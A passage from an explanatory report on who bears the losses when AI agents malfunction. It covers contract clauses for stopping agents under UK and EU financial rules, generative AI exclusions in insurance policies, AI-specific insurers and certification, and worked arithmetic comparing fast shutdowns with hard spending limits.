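- the firm, its auditors and the regulator can get at the relevant data
- there is a plan for recovering from disasters, with regular tests of backup facilities where necessary.

The rules don't bind the supplier directly, so the firm has to write them into the contract. A supplier that refuses could lose every customer subject to the same rules.

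SYSC 8 is still an imperfect way to require a means of stopping an agent. A firm with the right to end a contract may still be unable to halt an agent within minutes, and the chapter sets no response time. It also doesn't treat buying standardised services as critical or important. The chapter might cover a bank's trading agent but not the agent that buys its printer paper, and suppliers may argue that a general-purpose model is a standardised service.

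The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires their technology contracts for critical or important functions to include precise performance targets and to make the supplier test its contingency plans. A bank could include a maximum time for halting an agent among these targets, though the Act does not require this one.

Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators could also publish guidance on what information companies should obtain from their AI suppliers. The guidance could include a model clause on stopping agents, with blanks for the response time and the liability cap. Writing the clause would cost regulators little, and companies outside finance could copy it. Once a supplier has built and tested a shutdown for its bank customers, it can also offer the same shutdown to a printing company more cheaply.

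## How insurers price and exclude the risk

The printing company can try to insure any losses that its contract with the supplier leaves it to pay. It probably already has several business policies, but insurers wrote most of them with careless people, outside attackers or damaged property in mind. A wrong order placed by an agent may involve none of these.

### Where ordinary policies may fail

| Policy | Loss it might cover | Where it may fail |
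|---|---|---|
| General liability, for injury to other people, damage to their property and some harms such as defamation | A solvent fire burns down the neighbour's building | The loss is purely financial, or the policy excludes AI |
| Cyber | A coding agent deletes the live database | Nobody broke in, because the agent used a valid password |
| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | The agent wastes a publisher's money | The wording requires a person's mistake, or buying paper is not a professional service |
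| Directors' and officers' | Shareholders sue the board for ignoring warnings that nobody could stop the agent | It covers the claim against the directors, not what the agent spent |

Coverage depends heavily on a policy's exact wording. Some cyber policies pay only after an attack, while others also cover accidental system failures. Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may cover lost business when an AI logistics platform fails. Such a policy might have covered some of PocketOS's losses from its 30-hour outage.

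Even without human error, the insurer may have to defend the printing company. In the US, an insurer's duty to defend its customer usually depends on what the claimant alleges, and someone who sues the company will normally allege that a person was careless, for instance in giving the agent a purchasing account.

The company's own overspending is harder to insure. If its agent orders forty pallets of paper instead of four, nobody is hurt, nothing is damaged and the seller only wants to be paid. The company would probably have to pay that bill itself under all four policies. Overspending may therefore be the hardest of a purchasing agent's mistakes to insure, even though it is the most ordinary.

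Insurance lawyers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the early 2000s, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies. Silent cover can help a policyholder, but *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that it could also leave claims in dispute.

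### The generative AI exclusions

In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to add them to a policy (PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

| Form | What it removes | What the printing company might lose |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | Cover for the solvent fire and for a false post about a seller |
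| CG 40 48 | Cover for personal and advertising injury only | Cover for the false post, but not for the fire |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for injury and property damage under a separate policy for products and completed work | Cover for readers who fall ill from an ink the agent chose |

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. A purchasing agent that writes emails and orders almost certainly meets this definition.

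The words "arising out of" may give CG 40 47 a broad scope. According to *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, it may apply even if AI was only one of several causes. On that reading, the printing company would lose its cover if the agent's order contributed to the fire, even if it could show that poor ventilation was also a cause. The wording also doesn't specify whose AI it means, so if a seller's agent sent the wrong drum to a company that uses no AI, an insurer might still refuse that company's claim.

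Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that there was no leading case on AI exclusions (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies. It applies to any use of AI, the policyholder's AI procedures and any breach of a legal duty concerning AI. If shareholders sued a board for running agents that nobody could stop, an insurer using this wording would have a strong case for refusing to pay.

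### Filings are not policies

In most US states, insurers file new forms with the regulator. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, covering every state except Minnesota. Of these, 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes). *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April.

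That headline goes further than the evidence, because the 2,369 records are filings. An insurer that files a form in ten states can then attach it to thousands of policies or to none. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from an association of independent insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The filings do show that insurers want the option of excluding the risk. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found that regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of them.

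Insuraviews also found that about 40% of the AI exclusions filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a company's main policy reaches its limit. Suppose the printing company has $1 million of general liability cover and a $9 million umbrella policy above it. If only the umbrella policy excludes AI and an agent causes a $10 million fire, the company would have to pay $9 million itself.

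### Insurance sold for AI

Some insurers now sell the cover that others are removing, although the law firm Fenwick observes that exclusions are more common.

Testudo, a start-up selling through the Lloyd's of London market, planned to launch a policy at the end of 2025 for companies that use other firms' generative AI. The policy is "claims-made", so it covers claims brought while it is in force. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* lists what the policy would cover: third parties' financial losses from negligent AI errors, injury, property damage, defamation, intellectual property infringement and accidental disclosure of data. It gives no limits or prices.

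Testudo's policy covers only claims by outsiders, so it could help the printing company with the neighbour's fire or the publisher's lost money, but not with its own bill for forty pallets. Testudo would not insure developers, or companies that customise a model to build a particular application, so a printing company that retrained an open model to do its purchasing might not qualify.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance for AI agents with audits and certificates (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, offers its business customers a way to get insurance through AIUC's certificate. One ElevenLabs agent, which answered property enquiries, passed certification in four weeks after extra testing and repairs.

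According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the San Francisco start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that can block actions risks its own money if it is slow to do so. It could also be tempted to block too much, because it pays for losses from bad actions but not for losses from blocking good ones.

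Munich Re, a German reinsurer, and Armilla, which also sells through Lloyd's, entered the market earlier. But availability varies by trade. Trades Coverage found no "admitted" policy (one approved by state regulators) that would restore the AI cover contractors had lost.

### What underwriters ask for

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is the most detailed public guide to what an insurer of AI agents might require. *What is AIUC-1*, by CompliancePoint, a consultancy that helps companies comply with such standards, summarises the standard's controls.

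| Safeguard | What AIUC-1 asks for, in CompliancePoint's summary |
|---|---|
| Hard limits | Technical controls that keep tool calls within the agent's authority |
| Human review | Alerts that flag high-risk outputs for a person, and ways for users to intervene |
| Logs | Records of the agent's processes, actions and outputs, where the law permits |
| Tests | Outside tests of tool calls and harmful outputs at least every three months |
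| Emergency plans | Written plans for failures, with a named person responsible |
| Kill switch | None named, and no maximum time for halting an agent |

A supplier could build a stop to satisfy the intervention controls, but the printing company could not learn from a certificate how many minutes that stop takes. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, compared AIUC-1 with its own list of agent risks and found eight areas that may need new or stronger requirements. One is runtime containment, which means restricting an agent while it works.

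AIUC's overlapping roles also raise doubts about its certification. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this with the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, gave inflated ratings to companies that paid them. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on a certified agent that failed. This is a fair reply as long as AIUC insures most of the agents it certifies, because it earns a fee and takes on no risk when it certifies an agent without insuring it.

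Zeltser also points out that the supplier decides which agent and tools the audit covers. The certificate may therefore not cover the mailbox and purchasing account that the printing company adds.

Questions borrowed from cyber insurance may not help much either. Erin Kenneally says that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, so she has a commercial interest in that figure, but it fits the PocketOS deletion, which a stronger login would not have prevented.

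A company can lose its cover by answering an insurer's question incorrectly. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy, saying the customer had misdescribed its use of multi-factor login, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. A company that tells its insurer it can stop its agents takes a similar risk if it has never tried to. In the UK, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to tell its insurer about every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. A printing company in Leeds that failed its night-time drill would probably have to disclose that.

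Insuraviews expects insurers to start separating blanket exclusions from those that restore cover if a company discloses its AI use and an auditor can check it. If that happens, a company that switches off its logs to avoid creating evidence could lose its insurance.

### The price of a slow stop

No insurer appears to have published a different price for deployers that have a working way to stop their agents. Simple arithmetic suggests the difference could be large. Suppose 2% of deployers have an incident each year, and the agent involved does $10,000 of harm a minute until someone stops it.

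| Response time | Loss per incident | Expected loss per deployer each year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 minutes | $3 million | 0.02 × $3 million = $60,000 |
| 10 minutes | $100,000 | 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 |

The premium has to exceed the expected loss to cover the insurer's expenses and profit. If 60 cents of each premium dollar goes to claims, the insurer would charge about $100,000 a year for the slow response and $3,300 for the fast one.

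The fast response won't work every time. Suppose it fails in one incident out of 20, and the agent then runs for the full 300 minutes. A hard limit that cuts the agent off after $250,000 of harm would work without anyone responding.

| Safeguard | Expected loss each year | Largest loss in one incident |
|---|---|---|
| Stop within 10 minutes that fails one time in 20 | $4,900 | $3 million |
| Hard limit of $250,000, with no stop | $5,000 | $250,000 |
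| Both | $2,150 | $250,000 |

The stop and the hard limit have nearly the same average loss, but an insurer would much prefer the limit because it must hold enough money to pay the largest claim it might plausibly face, and holding $3 million costs more than holding $250,000. The hard limit also protects the insurer if its estimates are wrong. If the stop fails on a Friday evening and the agent runs for 48 hours, the loss is $28.8 million, whereas the hard limit would still keep it to $250,000.

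An insurer can protect itself more simply by capping the policy's payout than by limiting the agent, but a payout cap leaves the deployer with the rest of the loss. A hard limit on the agent prevents the loss. Such limits work best for spending, because a payment system can enforce them but cannot cap the damage from a fire.

### One fault, many claims

Insurance works because most customers don't have a loss in the same year. If an insurer covers 100 deployers and their incidents are unrelated, it will see six or fewer incidents in more than 99% of years. If each incident costs $3 million, $18 million would nearly always cover the year's losses.

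Now suppose all 100 deployers use the same model, and there is a 2% chance each year that a bad update makes every one of their agents fail on the same night. The expected cost is still $6 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and then $300 million at once. If each deployer pays an annual premium of $100,000, the insurer needs 30 years to collect that much, even if it has no other expenses.

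Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices, so one mistake leads to thousands of identical claims. Agents can spread a fault further, because a single model may serve companies in every industry. An insurer that spreads its risk across printers, banks and hospitals may still depend on one developer. It can limit how many of its customers use any one model, or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but a faulty update to a widely used model could affect reinsurers too.

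Hard limits help here too. If each of the 100 agents has a $250,000 limit, the worst night costs $25 million instead of $300 million. Fast stops are less reliable because they can also fail together. If every deployer depends on the same supplier's pause button and the supplier's servers are down, all 100 agents keep running.

### What stays with the deployer

Even a company with good insurance keeps part of the risk. Suppose its policy pays up to $1 million once the company has paid the first $100,000 itself, an amount called the retention. If an agent runs for 300 minutes and does $3 million of harm, the insurer pays $1 million and the company pays $2 million. If the harm accrues at a steady rate and someone stops the agent after ten minutes, the loss is $100,000 and the company pays all of it. Insurance therefore mainly protects a company that can stop its agents quickly against cases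 where the stop fails.

The company needs cash or credit to cover its $2 million share. Under US accounting rules, it can't record a loss just because its agent might fail next year. It records one when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. Its accounts may therefore show nothing until after the incident, so managers have to plan for the $2 million separately.

A company listed on a US stock exchange must also tell investors about material risks, and it may mislead them if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue part of a claim that Google's parent company had misled them in this way about a security flaw. A company whose agents have already caused serious losses would risk a similar claim if it wrote only that agents "could" make mistakes.

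Directors' insurance may cover such a lawsuit, unless the policy has an exclusion like Berkley's. McMullin expects the first court disputes over AI exclusions to involve directors' and professional liability policies, because many AI lawsuits concern what companies told their shareholders.

### Whether insurers can enforce good practice

Supporters of insurance hope it will do some of a regulator's work. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, is a precedent. It checked for cracks in the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if they exploded. An insurer of agents could similarly charge more to a company that can't stop its agent at night, or refuse to cover it. The insurer could also act faster than a legislature and change its requirements every year.

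Insurers have little loss history for agents. If the true rate is two incidents per 100 deployers a year, an insurer with 100 customers has a 13% chance of seeing none in its first year, and might conclude that agents are safe. To measure the rate to within half a percentage point, it would need a year of records from about 3,000 deployers. It would need even more records to measure how much the ability to stop an agent reduces losses, and by then most of its customers would have moved to newer models.

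Insurers can reward some safeguards without good data on how often agents fail. A $250,000 spending limit keeps each overspend below $250,000 regardless of the failure rate, but insurers need evidence to decide how much having a manager on call is worth. They may therefore demand spending caps and narrow permissions well before they offer discounts for the ability to stop agents quickly.

Insurers can also exclude AI altogether, which requires no data or inspections. McMullin thinks competition may limit this, because companies that use AI everywhere won't want a policy that excludes it, and some insurers will choose to cover the risk and charge for it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).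 Brokers benefit from policies their clients want to buy, but his objection is sound while nobody knows how courts will interpret "arising out of" in an exclusion.

An exclusion gives a deployer a reason to control its agents, because the deployer will have to pay for the harm they cause. But the deployer has this reason only if it knows about the exclusion, and Kenneally believes many companies have lost cover for AI without noticing. The exclusion also doesn't help a neighbour whose building burns down if the printing company can't afford to pay.
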